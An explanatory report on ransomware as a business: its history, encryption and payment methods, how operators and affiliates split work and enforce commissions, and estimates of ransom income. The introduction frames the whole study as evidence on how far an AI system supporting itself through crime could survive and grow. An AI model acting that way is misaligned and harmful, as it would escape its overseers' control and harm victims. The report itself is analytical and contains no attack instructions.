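# The ransomware economy: how far a criminal business run entirely online can sustain itself and grow

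## What is ransomware, and why study it as a business?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks people out of their computers or files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand money for restoring access. The word also covers the wider crime of breaking into an organisation's network, copying and encrypting its data, and bargaining over a price. Hospitals, universities, local councils and a fuel pipeline have all been victims. The political economist Anja Shortland has written a history of the trade, *Dark Screens*, and Cedarbaum, Shortland and Patja (2026), in *The Shadowy World of Ransomware with Professor Anja Shortland*, put its cost to the world economy at $75 billion a year. Criminals receive only a small part of a sum like that. The security researcher Weaver (2021), in *The Ransomware Problem Is a Bitcoin Problem*, guessed that the wider damage is ten to a hundred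 times the ransoms.

The people behind ransomware attacks work in something like an industry, with suppliers, commissions, terms of service and a chat window for dealing with victims. But they lack most of what a lawful firm relies on. A ransomware group cannot register as a company, sue a partner who cheats it or open a bank account in its own name. Can an actor that exists only online cover its costs, survive attack and grow under these limits? An AI system that tried to support itself illegally would start with the same handicaps, and ransomware offers more than a decade of evidence on how much they matter.

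That evidence is limited because groups that operate online still have members who live and work in particular countries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) write in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that gangs such as EvilCorp have run much like ordinary employers, with offices, salaries and sick pay. Russian-language criminals carry out most of the high-profile attacks on Britain, and the two agencies think it highly likely that, in most cases, the Russian state does no more than tolerate them. Even toleration helps them a lot, because a government that will neither prosecute nor extradite them gives them a refuge that software can't provide. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a group's staying power comes from working online and how much from that refuge.

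### One attack, from break-in to payment

On 1 June 2020 a gang known as NetWalker attacked the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a medical-research institution then working on Covid-19. Staff unplugged computers to stop the malware spreading. An anonymous tip let a BBC News reporter watch the university haggle with its attackers in a live chat, as described in *How hackers extorted $1.14m from University of California, San Francisco*.

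An attack like this usually starts well before any computer stops working. Most break-ins are opportunistic, according to the NCSC and NCA. Criminals scan the internet for equipment with known flaws, or buy stolen passwords in bulk, and only afterwards work out which of the organisations they can get into could pay. Some criminals, known as *initial access brokers*, specialise entirely in this stage. They check that a way in still works, look up the company's size and sell the access, typically for thousands of dollars.

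The buyer is often an *affiliate*, an attacker who uses ransomware that somebody else wrote. The *operator*, the group that maintains the software, its control panel and the decryption keys, takes a cut of each ransom, commonly a fifth. Both criminals and police call this arrangement *ransomware-as-a-service*.

Once inside, the attacker takes time to look around. *Maze ransomware*, a briefing from the US health department (HHS), describes how an attack with one strain might run. In the first week, the intruders get in and capture administrator accounts. In the second, they explore the network and copy data out of it. Encryption comes in the third week, and for many victims it is the first sign of trouble.

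*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reconstructs the remaining steps from a database that leaked in 2025 from LockBit, once one of the most prolific groups. The victim finds a ransom note with a link to a private chat page, where the affiliate names a price and answers questions. A doubtful victim can send a few encrypted files and get them back restored, as proof that recovery is possible. Once the two sides agree on a price, the victim pays in cryptocurrency and the affiliate passes on the operator's share. The operator releases the *decryptor*, the program and key that restore all the files, only after receiving that share. Even the free test often took hours, because affiliates had to wait for the "boss" to come online and do it.

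The attackers first demanded $3 million from UCSF. The university offered $780,000 and said that the pandemic had devastated its finances, as the blogger Dissent (2020) noted in *BBC got to spectate ransomware negotiations with NetWalker*. It eventually paid about $1.14 million, a little over a third of the demand and nearly 50% more than it had offered. In a statement reproduced in SecureWorld's *How do ransomware negotiations work*, the university said it had paid for a tool to unlock the encrypted data and "the return of the data they ..."

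### Holding the key

A ransomware extortionist must leave victims no way to recover their files without paying, and must collect the money without being traced by the police. The first known attack failed to block other ways of recovering the files, and was a poor way to collect money without being traced.

In December 1989 somebody posted 20,000 floppy disks to attendees of a World Health Organization conference on AIDS. The disks appeared to contain medical information. Eddy Willems, who worked for a Belgian insurer, put one into his computer. Some days later the machine locked and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. Willems worked out how to reverse the damage and paid nothing, but other people lost years of work. Police traced the box to Joseph Popp, a Harvard-trained biologist, and arrested him at Amsterdam's airport. Nobody seems to know whether any victim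 paid, according to ABC 17 News' *The bizarre story of the inventor of ransomware*.

The AIDS trojan, as the program became known, scrambled file names with a key stored in its own code. Anyone who took the program apart could find the key and undo the attack for every victim. Young and Yung (2017) recall in *Cryptovirology* how, in the mid-1990s, they found a way for criminals to fix this weakness. They were a former hacker and a cryptographer at Columbia University who wanted to know how bad malicious software could get, and they published their solution in 1996.

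Their scheme relies on public-key cryptography, which uses a public key that can only lock and a private key that unlocks. The malware carries the public key. On each victim's machine, it generates a new random key, encrypts the files with it, locks that key with the public key, and erases the unlocked copy. The victim needs the random key to restore the files, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key stays with the attacker. An analyst who takes the malware apart will find the public key, which can't recover the files.

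The random key is different for each victim, so a key that one victim pays for cannot decrypt another's files. This lets the attacker charge every victim separately.

Criminals took years to develop ransomware that reliably stopped victims from recovering their files without paying. *Ransomware* (Hampton and Baig, 2015) compares 29 variants released between 1989 and 2015. GPCode, the first program to put the 1996 idea into practice, appeared in the mid-2000s, but many versions of it had weak keys or left recoverable copies of the original files on the disk.

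### Collecting the money

Payment was the harder problem because, before about 2012, criminals who wanted money from strangers online mostly had to go through card companies and banks, which could cut them off. In the years up to 2011, many fraudsters frightened people into buying useless antivirus software. When card companies cracked down on the sellers, the trade, as Hampton and Baig put it, dried up almost overnight.

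Weaver gives a similar example from a research group he belonged to, which studied gangs selling pharmaceuticals through spam email in the late 2000s. The gangs grossed roughly $100 million a year. Much like ransomware groups now, they worked through affiliates and were ignored by the Russian authorities. They could replace a blocked website at will, but they needed to process card payments, and nearly all of them used the same three banks. After a newspaper reported this, the accounts closed within days, and the trade in fake Viagra effectively ended in less than a year.

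CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, had a way around the banks. It combined sound public-key encryption with payment in Bitcoin, and the NCSC and NCA regard it as the point where ransomware became a viable business. Its victims were mostly individuals and small firms, and they paid a few hundred dollars each. Some used MoneyPak, a prepaid voucher sold in American shops. By April 2014 it had attacked more than 200,000 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* (2014), where Cole also announced charges against a Russian national, Evgeniy Bogachev. (Hampton and Baig give the credit for the full recipe to CTB-Locker, a program of 2014 that added Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Their own comparison still has CryptoLocker using Bitcoin first.)

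Cole repeated an estimate that CryptoLocker had taken more than $27 million in its first two months. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) traced Bitcoin payments to 35 strains, including CryptoLocker, and could confirm only $12.8 million in total between 2013 and mid-2017. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the second is a minimum. It counts only payments to addresses that the researchers could tie to an attack, and it leaves out MoneyPak payments altogether. Still, figures for criminal income have varied this widely from the start.

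Cryptocurrency made the real difference for large ransoms. A prepaid voucher can cover a $300 ransom but not one of $3 million. Weaver considers three ways to move a $5 million ransom and concludes that only cryptocurrency works. A bank transfer fails because even a corrupt bank would risk its own access to the financial system. Cash fails because $5 million in hundred-dollar bills weighs about 50 kilograms and somebody has to carry it across a border. His essay argues for suppressing Bitcoin, and nobody has tested his view of corrupt banks on ransoms of this size, but the spam case gives that view decent support.

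Criminals who use Bitcoin can be traced and sometimes identified, although news stories often call it anonymous and untraceable. Every payment is recorded in a *blockchain*, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows addresses (strings of letters and digits) instead of names, but Paquet-Clouston and colleagues explain how analysts connect them. If two addresses fund the same transaction, one person presumably holds the keys to both. Analysts use such links across the ledger to group addresses into clusters. When they find that one address in a cluster belongs to a known exchange or gang, they attribute the whole cluster to it. The method does make mistakes, and criminals can make it less reliable by mixing their coins with other people's.

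No institution can refuse to carry a Bitcoin payment. Moneyness' *Why do ransomware gangs like bitcoin* (2021), a post on an economics blog, argues that the gangs chose bitcoin for this resistance to censorship, using UCSF's $1.14 million payment as its example. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Weaver point out in Schneier on Security's *Disrupting Ransomware by Disrupting Bitcoin* that kidnappers have always run their greatest risk when they pick up the ransom. A ransomware group can collect it from another continent, but is exposed later, when it tries to turn traceable coins into money it can spend.

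### Bigger victims and stolen data

For the first few years, attackers infected as many machines as they could and demanded a small ransom for each. Occasionally a victim paid more, as when Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its systems back. In 2017 two outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread by themselves through company networks around the world. Neither worked well as extortion, because paying could not produce a working key, but they showed how much harm encryption could do to a large organisation.

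The NCSC and NCA saw criminals turn towards such targets in 2018, a practice known as *big game hunting*, and attributed the shift partly to the growth of lawful trade in cryptocurrency. A thief who steals records has to find a buyer and accept the buyer's price, while an extortionist sells them back to the owner, who cannot do without them. *How to Cut Down on Ransomware Attacks Without Banning Bitcoin* (Schneier and Weaver, 2021) observes that nobody values data more than its original owner. A family might pay a few hundred dollars for its photographs, but a manufacturer whose production line has stopped may pay much more because it is losing money by the hour.

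Large organisations can also afford backups, and a company that can restore its own systems does not need a decryptor. Businesses were getting better at this by the end of the decade. In November 2019 the group behind the Maze ransomware found another way to put pressure on a victim, which was to publish its files. The group had broken into Allied Universal, an American security-staffing firm, and copied files before encrypting them. When the firm missed the deadline to pay, Maze published almost 700 megabytes of the stolen files and said this was a tenth of what it held, according to a report that Dissent (2019) passed on in *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware, Stolen Data Leaked*. The group had demanded 300 bitcoins, then about $2.3 million, to decrypt the network.

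Extortionists had made such threats before. Maze was among the first to carry one out in public, as the security firm Sophos points out in *Maze ransomware*. Maze then built a *leak site*, a website where a group names victims who have not paid and posts their files. Other gangs were already copying the idea by January 2020, when *Maze team continues its campaign of naming shaming and dumping victims data* appeared. NetWalker also had a leak site, and listed UCSF on it within three days of the attack.

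*Data extortion* is demanding money in return for not publishing stolen data, whether or not the attacker also encrypts the victim's systems. Backups don't protect against it. Some groups now choose their method by sector. The NCSC and NCA describe attackers who encrypt the systems of logistics companies and manufacturers, which can't work without them, but steal data without encrypting anything at law firms and healthcare providers, where confidentiality matters more. Attackers also exploit victims' fear of being fined for losing personal data. This threat is partly a bluff, because a regulator can fine a company for the breach even if the files are never published.

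The weak point of data extortion is that victims can't verify that the group has deleted its copy of their data, whereas they can test a decryptor on a few files before paying. NetWalker could have kept a copy of the data it "returned" to UCSF. BreachExchange's *Maze ransomware was behind Pensacola “cyber event,” Florida officials say* quotes the Maze operators' answer to this problem, given to the journalist Lawrence Abrams: "If we disclose it who will believe us?" A group that published files after taking the money would find the next victim less willing to pay. Because no court will enforce the bargain, the victim can rely only on the group's interest in its own reputation, which lasts only as long as the group expects to need its name.

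Leak sites have since become one of the main ways for outsiders to count victims, but they miss those who pay before a group names them. Listed victims can also disappear. In *UCSF admits it paid NetWalker more than $1 million ransom*, Dissent (2020) recalled seeing UCSF on NetWalker's site on 4 June and finding the entry gone on 19 June. News of the payment came out a week later.

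## How do operators and affiliates divide the work and the money?

Once an operator has set up the software, chat pages and leak site, serving a hundred affiliates costs little more than serving one. But each new victim's network takes days of skilled work to break into. By leaving the break-ins to affiliates, an operator can expand without hiring attackers.

CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, says operators charge affiliates through upfront payments, subscriptions, a cut of the profits, or a combination. The cut matters most for growth, because an affiliate who earns nothing costs the operator almost nothing. The operator pays no wages and doesn't need to know who the affiliates are. LockBit had 194 affiliates between 2022 and 2024, according to police figures reproduced by Gray and colleagues. Many had no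 connection with one another, and their methods varied so much that CISA considered the variety a problem for defenders.

An operator can also recruit people it would have struggled to hire. Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino all worked in the American cybersecurity industry. In 2023 they attacked several US victims with ransomware from the group BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, and agreed to give its administrators 20% of whatever they took. Martino's job included negotiating for ransomware victims, and he passed his clients' confidential information to attackers to push the ransoms up. BlackCat's administrators got this expertise at no fixed cost, while the three men lived where the FBI could easily arrest them. In April 2026 a court sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using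 ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware*.

### LockBit's arrangement, step by step

The leaked LockBit database covers about four months from December 2024, when the group was trying to recover from a police operation. A newcomer who followed an invitation link received a new address for paying a $777 entry fee, in Bitcoin or in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides payments. In an interview quoted by the security firm Searchlight Cyber, LockBit's leader called the fee "symbolic" and boasted that anyone who paid it could start work within five minutes.

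The fee added very little to LockBit's income. If everyone who registered had paid, the group would have collected $56,721. Gray and colleagues found only $9,449 on the Bitcoin blockchain, though they could not see Monero payments, and LockBit may have waived the fee for some people. They suspect that the group set the fee low and stopped vetting applicants because its better attackers had left. Beginners got a basic control panel, and LockBit promised one with more features to those who proved themselves.

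Next the affiliate created a *build*, a copy of the ransomware tailored to a target. The affiliate entered the victim's website and estimated revenue, and chose a version for Windows, Linux or ESXi (a system that runs many virtual machines on one server). The panel then generated an encryptor for the affiliate to use and a matching decryptor that the affiliate could not access.

After agreeing on a price with the affiliate, the victim paid into the affiliate's own wallet, which was unusual in the ransomware trade. In the cases that Gray and colleagues traced, the affiliate sent about 20% within 24 hours to an address the operator controlled, and LockBit's administrator posted the decryptor only after that transfer.

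Searchlight Cyber found that some victims who had paid waited days for their files to be unlocked, and some never got them back.

### Enforcing a commission without courts

An affiliate who received $1 million in their own wallet would be tempted to keep all of it, and LockBit could not realistically sue for its commission. LockBit enforced payment by controlling the decryptor, which it alone held. It also hosted the chat, so it could see the agreed price. If the affiliate didn't pay the commission, a victim who had paid the ransom would get nothing.

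This hold is indirect. When the operator withholds a decryptor, the victim suffers. The affiliate already has the money but stands to lose future business, because LockBit can close the account and later victims will be slower to pay if they hear that payment doesn't bring the files back. That should be enough to stop an affiliate who plans another attack next month from cheating, but the hold is much weaker on one who has just collected an enormous ransom and could retire on it.

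In the available records, affiliates paid their commissions. Gray and colleagues matched a commission to each of 18 ransoms, and the commissions came to 19% of the total ransom money. However, they found these ransoms by looking for chats that ended with a payment address and then a decryptor, so an affiliate who kept the whole ransom might not appear in the sample.

Stolen data gives the operator no such hold, because the affiliate has a copy and nobody needs a key. In October 2026 the security firm CloudSEK exposed Azazel, an affiliate of a group called The Gentlemen, who had taken several terabytes of data from victims in six countries. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Azazel set up his own leak site, Leakned, and kept the money from more than two dozen victims, passing none of it through The Gentlemen's programme. CloudSEK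 learned of this from two servers he had left open to the internet, so other affiliates may be doing the same thing more carefully.

There are hints that affiliates also cheat operators in attacks that encrypt files. TechRadar's *Scammers pose as ransomware recovery agents* describes a group called Ransom Busters, which told victims that it had hacked the gangs' control panels and offered them decryption keys for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers following the case thought the sellers were probably the affiliates behind the attacks. If so, the affiliates were trying to collect payment without the operator knowing.

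### When the operator collects first

In most groups the victim pays the operator, who then passes on the affiliate's share. This keeps the affiliate from taking the whole ransom, but it tempts the operator to do so. By the time the ransom arrives, the affiliate has done all the work and has little left to bargain with.

On 22 July 2025 an affiliate called hastalamuerte complained on RAMP, a criminal forum, that the operators of the Qilin group owed him about $48,000 in commission. Public complaint is one of the few remedies an affiliate has, and it can hurt operators because they recruit on the same forums. Hastalamuerte went on to found a rival group, The Gentlemen, but he was already leaving Qilin when he complained. Halcyon's *Threat Assessment The Gentlemen* reports that a sample of the new group's ransomware had surfaced five days earlier, with the address of its leak site already built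 in. Disputes can involve far larger sums. In 2024 an affiliate accused BlackCat's operators of keeping the whole of a $22 million ransom.

LockBit turned this fear into a selling point. "Payment is received in your wallets," its administrator promised in an early advertisement. According to Sophos' *LockBit in Action*, LockBit became the most prolific operation of its time because it let affiliates handle negotiations and payments. The group was also lucky that two rivals, DarkSide and Avaddon, shut down in mid-2021, just as it released a new version. CISA attributes part of the influx of affiliates to those closures.

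### Dividing $1 million

Affiliates usually keep 80% and operators take 20%, but The Gentlemen offer affiliates 90%. According to Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models*, another group, Anubis, began advertising in February 2025 with three rates. Affiliates keep 80% if they encrypt the victim's files, 60% if they only steal data, and 50% if they want help extorting a victim they have already broken into.

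| How the group divides a $1 million ransom | Affiliate | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit and BlackCat | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| The Gentlemen | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Anubis, stolen data only | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Anubis, help with extortion | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Anubis's operators take a larger share of the ransom when they do more of the work. In data-theft cases, they study the stolen files and write what they call an "investigative article" about the victim's secrets. They show it to the victim privately and threaten to publish it. They also say they will report the breach to regulators and tell the victim's customers.

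Several people may have to share the affiliate's portion. Goldberg, Martin and Martino received about $1.2 million from one victim. After BlackCat took its 20%, they had about $960,000 to launder, or $320,000 each if they split it evenly. Somebody leaked part of The Gentlemen's internal chats in May 2026, and Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) found in them that two or three attackers often worked on a victim together and divided the affiliate's 90%.

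Raising an affiliate's share of ransoms from 80% to 90% increases the affiliate's income by an eighth and halves the operator's. The Gentlemen's administrator, who keeps 10%, therefore needs twice as much ransom to earn the same amount as an operator who keeps 20%. The affiliate also depends on the operator to pay the promised share. If an operator who promises 90% fails to pay the affiliate for one in every nine ransoms of equal size, the affiliate receives 80% overall.

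People in the trade seem to judge ransomware programmes partly by whether they pay and what percentage they take. In the leaked chats, The Gentlemen's administrator, who is very probably hastalamuerte, went through a list of rival programmes and would consider only two. One was DragonForce, and he pointed out that it pays people. When Anubis came up, he asked what percentage it took.

### Salaried staff, solo campaigns and "cartels"

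A group can also employ its attackers instead of using affiliates. Conti, one of the largest groups until 2022, paid many of its members a wage, as its leaked chats revealed. An employer keeps the money that would have gone to affiliates, and can train people and choose the targets. But it has to pay wages even in months when no victim pays, and employees who work together every day learn a lot about one another, which is a security risk.

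Some current groups are closed in a similar way, although little is public about how they pay their members. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) gives figures for two of them, Play and SafePay. Play picks its targets centrally, and 85% of the victims it listed in the first quarter of 2026 were American, compared with about half for ransomware as a whole. Its listings rose from 74 in the last quarter of 2025 to 121 in the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, SafePay's listings fell from 97 to 22, and its leak site was inactive for several weeks. Two groups over two quarters are limited evidence, but keeping all the work in-house evidently doesn't guarantee a steady business.

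In its biggest campaigns, Cl0p instead finds a flaw in a product that many companies use and steals data from as many of them as it can at once. In early 2025 it listed about 390 victims after exploiting software made by Cleo, roughly one in six of the victims that ransomware groups named that quarter. A later campaign exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite. Its victims were concentrated in Canada and Australia and in the business services industry, presumably because many of the product's users are there.

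A campaign like Cl0p's doesn't need a separate affiliate for each break-in, so the group has fewer people to pay and fewer who might talk. But the income comes in bursts, and between campaigns Cl0p has to find or buy another flaw of the same quality. The group also relies on stolen data, and Check Point Research thinks mass thefts of this kind are bringing in less and less.

DragonForce, by contrast, loosened its programme. It started in August 2023 as an ordinary operator and took 20% of each ransom, according to Barracuda's *DragonForce Ransomware Cartel vs Everybody* (2025). In March 2025 it declared itself a "cartel", which is misleading because a cartel is normally a group of rivals who agree to keep prices up. Sophos' *DragonForce targets rivals in a play for dominance* describes the change as an offer to let affiliates use DragonForce's tools and servers under their own brand names.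 Affiliates can also bring their own malware and rent only the control panels, storage, negotiation tools, leak site and technical support.

This arrangement suits an experienced attacker who wants an independent name without having to run servers, and DragonForce gains customers whom a stricter programme would turn away. The shared servers are a risk, because anyone who gets into one member's account might learn about the other members and their victims. A member with its own brand can also take that brand elsewhere, as Devman did when it split from DragonForce in July 2025.

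DragonForce's cartel seems to have been mostly advertising. Check Point Research looked for its other members and found little. Bitdefender, another security firm, had linked one supposed sub-brand to a different criminal group, and a possible member called Obscura had listed only about 20 victims. DragonForce itself listed 101 victims in the first quarter of 2026, up 29% from the previous quarter.

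### Competing for affiliates

Affiliates can work for more than one operator and leave when they like. According to the security firm Group-IB, hastalamuerte's team built The Gentlemen while still nominally working for Qilin. Operators therefore have to keep courting the affiliates who bring in their money. LockBit was good at this early on. It disparaged competitors on criminal forums, paid people to get tattoos of its logo, and offered $1 million for information revealing its own leader's identity.

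Since 2025, operators have competed for affiliates most visibly by offering them a larger share of ransoms. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in June that The Gentlemen had become the second most active group by victim count, and attributed its rapid recruitment to its offer of 90%. The offer surely helped, but the group also had an unusual head start because its founders had already broken into about 14,700 FortiGate devices, a common make of firewall. It listed 38 victims within weeks of opening, which a commission rate alone could hardly have achieved.

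Recruitment has become more organised. Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026, somebody who claimed to have worked for both LockBit and Qilin advertised a new programme called Hyflock. The next day, Hastalamuerte was recruiting on BreachForums, a large criminal forum, and on 16 May the forum announced an official partnership with The Gentlemen.

Operators also compete on services. Arete's *Malware Spotlight Qilin Ransomware* describes a "Call Lawyer" button, added by Qilin in 2025, that lets an affiliate bring a supposed legal adviser into a negotiation. DragonForce offers to search stolen collections of more than 300 gigabytes for the most damaging files. Hunters International renamed itself World Leaks and gave its affiliates a tool that only steals data, for attackers who no longer want to encrypt it.

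A good reputation among victims also helps a group attract affiliates. Check Point Research argues that large groups invest in working decryptors to protect their reputation, while short-lived groups have little incentive to do so. A bug in Obscura's software permanently destroyed any file over one gigabyte, whether or not the victim paid.

All this should favour the largest groups, and for a while it did. In the first quarter of 2026 the ten largest had 71% of the victims listed on leak sites, the highest share in two years. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports, from Check Point's figures, that their share had dropped below half by the third quarter. The number of listed victims reached a record 2,830 that quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*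 (Palmer, 2026) still describes The Gentlemen and Qilin as dominant. The falling share and the dominance of these two groups can both be true if they are well ahead of a large and growing number of small groups.

One reason for the long tail may be that an operator's software has become easier to make. The Gentlemen's administrator told colleagues that he had built the group's control panel in three days with AI-assisted coding, though he added that you still have to understand what you are doing. Commissions have not collapsed, at least not everywhere, which suggests that affiliates pay for more than code. Dark Project, a newcomer that claimed 38 victims by November 2026, was offering affiliates the old 80% (Abdullahi, 2026, *Dark Project Ransomware Offers Hackers 80% Cut*).

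## How much money does ransomware take in, and how well is it known?

Ransomware groups took about $820 million from their victims in 2025, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis expects the figure to reach or pass $900 million as it finds more payments. If operators kept their usual fifth of the $820 million, together they earned about $165 million.

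Ransomware leaves better evidence of its income than most criminal trades do, because most ransoms are recorded on a public ledger. The payments aren't labelled as ransoms there, so analysts have to work out which ones are. For at least one group, a better search found 39 times as much money as the first attempt.

### Finding the payments

To estimate ransomware revenue, analysts start with *seed* addresses, which they know have received ransoms. These come from victims, ransom notes, security companies and leaked chats. Analysts then look for more addresses with the same owner, mainly by grouping those that fund the same transaction. They remove wallets and deposits unrelated to the crime, convert each remaining payment into dollars at that day's price and add up the total. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) reviewed 12 studies that used some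 version of this method. In the paper's own set of addresses, the median criminal group had only one seed.

For years there was little public evidence. The $12.8 million that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues confirmed for 2013 to 2017 went to about 7,200 addresses, all but a couple of hundred of which belonged to a single strain, Locky. In 2021 the website Ransomwhere began collecting ransom addresses from the public, along with evidence such as a screenshot of the demand. Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, combined its first six months of reports with older collections and counted 13,497 payments worth $101 million. The public had contributed only 198 of the addresses, but those received most of the money.

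This was because ransoms had become so unequal. The median payment in the collection was $1,176, while the meat processor JBS had paid $11 million in a single payment. Groups that worked through affiliates had received $95.7 million, and all the others $5.5 million. Oosthoek and colleagues warned that their data were incomplete and probably gave too much weight to NetWalker, for which they had fuller records. Chainalysis now puts payments for 2020 and 2021 alone at almost $1.9 billion, so the public collection can't have held much more than a twentieth of the money.

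*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) found much more by tracing payments from the people who send ransoms. Many victims hire a negotiator, who also buys and sends the bitcoin. Negotiators have less reason to hide the transactions before a ransom payment than criminals have to hide those after it. Two clusters of addresses, which probably belonged to one negotiator, had funded 41% of the ransoms to affiliate-based groups in Ransomwhere's records. The paper examined all the clusters' other payments and counted one as a ransom if it was worth at least one bitcoin, went to an address that had received no more than five payments, and was then moved on towards known ransomware addresses.

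This search, and a wider one along the same chains of transactions, added $677 million and brought the public total to about $917 million. The researchers compared their list with a second tracing company's labels. Of 1,013 addresses, 94% had sent at least some money to places with criminal links, and only eight looked like mistakes. That is a good result, although there is no complete list of ransoms to test it against. The same approach may not work again, because the negotiator's clusters became inactive in 2023. An earlier paper had exposed them, and the trading desk that may have run them closed that September.

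Chainalysis has more data, because it also gets information from police, financial institutions and companies that help victims. It had counted $3.8 billion in ransoms for 2019 to 2023. Cable and colleagues' collection covers slightly more years but totals about a quarter of that. Outsiders cannot verify the rest, because Chainalysis publishes neither the addresses nor a detailed account of its method.

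### What the count gets wrong

DeadBolt, which encrypts network storage devices, was the group whose estimated income grew 39-fold. Gomez and colleagues first took its Bitcoin addresses from two search engines that scan the internet for infected machines. They found 34 addresses that had received payments, worth $63,000. But DeadBolt also delivered its decryption keys through the Bitcoin blockchain, so each sale left a recognisable public trace. By looking for the keys, the researchers found $2.47 million in payments, of which their first search had caught only 2.6%.

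DeadBolt is unusual because it charged many victims small sums. Police and tracing companies look much harder for a $5 million ransom, so the gap is probably much smaller for large groups. Nobody can measure it, though, because other groups don't publish their keys.

Clustering didn't help with DeadBolt, and it found no new addresses for 40% of the 141 criminal groups that Gomez and colleagues examined. The method links addresses whose funds are spent in the same transaction, so it fails when a criminal spends each ransom separately.

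Clustering can also produce a total that is far too high. An exchange holds coins for many customers and controls all their addresses. If a criminal collects a ransom at one of these addresses, a careless analyst may add thousands or millions of strangers' addresses to the criminal's cluster. Researchers usually present their estimates as minimums, but this is valid only if they have removed the exchanges first.

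Tracing bitcoin also misses ransoms paid in Monero. These appear to make up a small share of the payments that American financial firms reported for 2022 to 2024. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, lists 55 Monero payments worth $25.8 million, compared with about $2 billion in bitcoin. However, victims who paid in Monero may also have avoided the firms that file these reports.

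Some victims pay mainly to keep an attack secret. In 2026 somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data without encrypting anything. The chats identified several victims who had paid for silence, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Tracing companies may learn of some of these payments in confidence, but they can't tell how many others they never hear about.

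### The annual totals

Chainalysis raises its estimates as it connects more addresses to attacks. The largest revision was for 2020. Cable and colleagues report a first estimate of $350 million for that year and a later one of $905 million. Chainalysis also raised its 2022 estimate by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate | Increase |
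|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $350 million | $905 million | 159% |
| 2022 | about $457 million | $567 million | 24% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | about $1.25 billion | 14% |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 10% |
| 2025 | $820 million | $900 million or so (expected) | 10% |

The revisions have been getting smaller, perhaps because Chainalysis now finds payments sooner, but they still affect comparisons between years. Chainalysis reported that ransomware income fell 8% in 2025, from $892 million to $820 million, but it had had an extra year to find the 2024 payments. At the same stage a year earlier, its estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so a like-for-like comparison shows a rise of about 1%.

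The evidence for a fall in 2024 is much stronger. Payments fell by 26% comparing the first estimates for each year, and by 29% comparing later ones. FinCEN, which used reports from financial firms instead of searching the blockchain, found a drop of a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million.

FinCEN's totals are oddly close to Chainalysis's worldwide figures, though, at more than 80% of them in both years. American victims may pay most of the world's ransoms, and some foreign victims may pay through American firms. But FinCEN also includes attempted payments, so it may be counting money that never reached a criminal. Chainalysis may also miss much of what victims pay outside the United States.

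In *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, put ransom payments for 2025 at about $850 million. The two companies' estimates are less than 4% apart. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both companies trace payments on public ledgers and depend partly on what victims and police disclose, so both can easily miss a payment that nobody reports. TRM Labs describes the crypto crime totals in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) as a floor and expects them to rise.

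TRM Labs also gives a much larger figure, $1.3 billion, for what it calls "ransomware-linked volume". This counts everything received by ransomware groups' wallets, including transfers from other ransomware groups and payments from cybercrime services. If a victim pays one group $1 million and that group passes it on to another, the volume can rise by $2 million. The volume fell by almost a third in 2025 while ransom payments stayed level, so using it to measure income would wrongly suggest a sharp drop.

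The later estimates put ransomware income at $905 million in 2020, and the 2025 figure will probably end up at about $900 million. Annual income ranged from $567 million to $1.25 billion in the years between, but the trade as a whole has not grown, even though the number of listed victims keeps reaching new records.

### How attacks can rise while income doesn't

Groups claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, and the median ransom rose by 368%, from $12,738 to $59,556. Total income barely moved. To see how all this can be true, it helps to split revenue into three parts:

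**revenue = victims × payment rate × mean payment**

The payment rate, the share of victims who pay, fell steeply. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024, and Chainalysis put it at 28% for 2025. At those rates, if the number of organisations attacked rose by half, from 100 to 150, the number that paid would still fall by a third, from about 63 to 42.

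The mean payment must have risen by about 37% if revenue fell by 8%, or by about 50% if revenue stayed level. Both figures are far below the 368% rise in the median payment. If the mean had risen that much, ransomware would have taken in about $2.8 billion in 2025.

The median is the middle payment when all payments are ranked by size, and it can rise sharply without anyone paying more. Suppose five victims pay $5,000, $10,000, $13,000, $60,000 and $900,000. The median is $13,000 and the total is $988,000. The next year, five similar victims are attacked, but the two that would have paid the least refuse, and the other three pay the same amounts as before. The median rises 362% to $60,000 and the mean rises 64%, while the total falls 1.5%.

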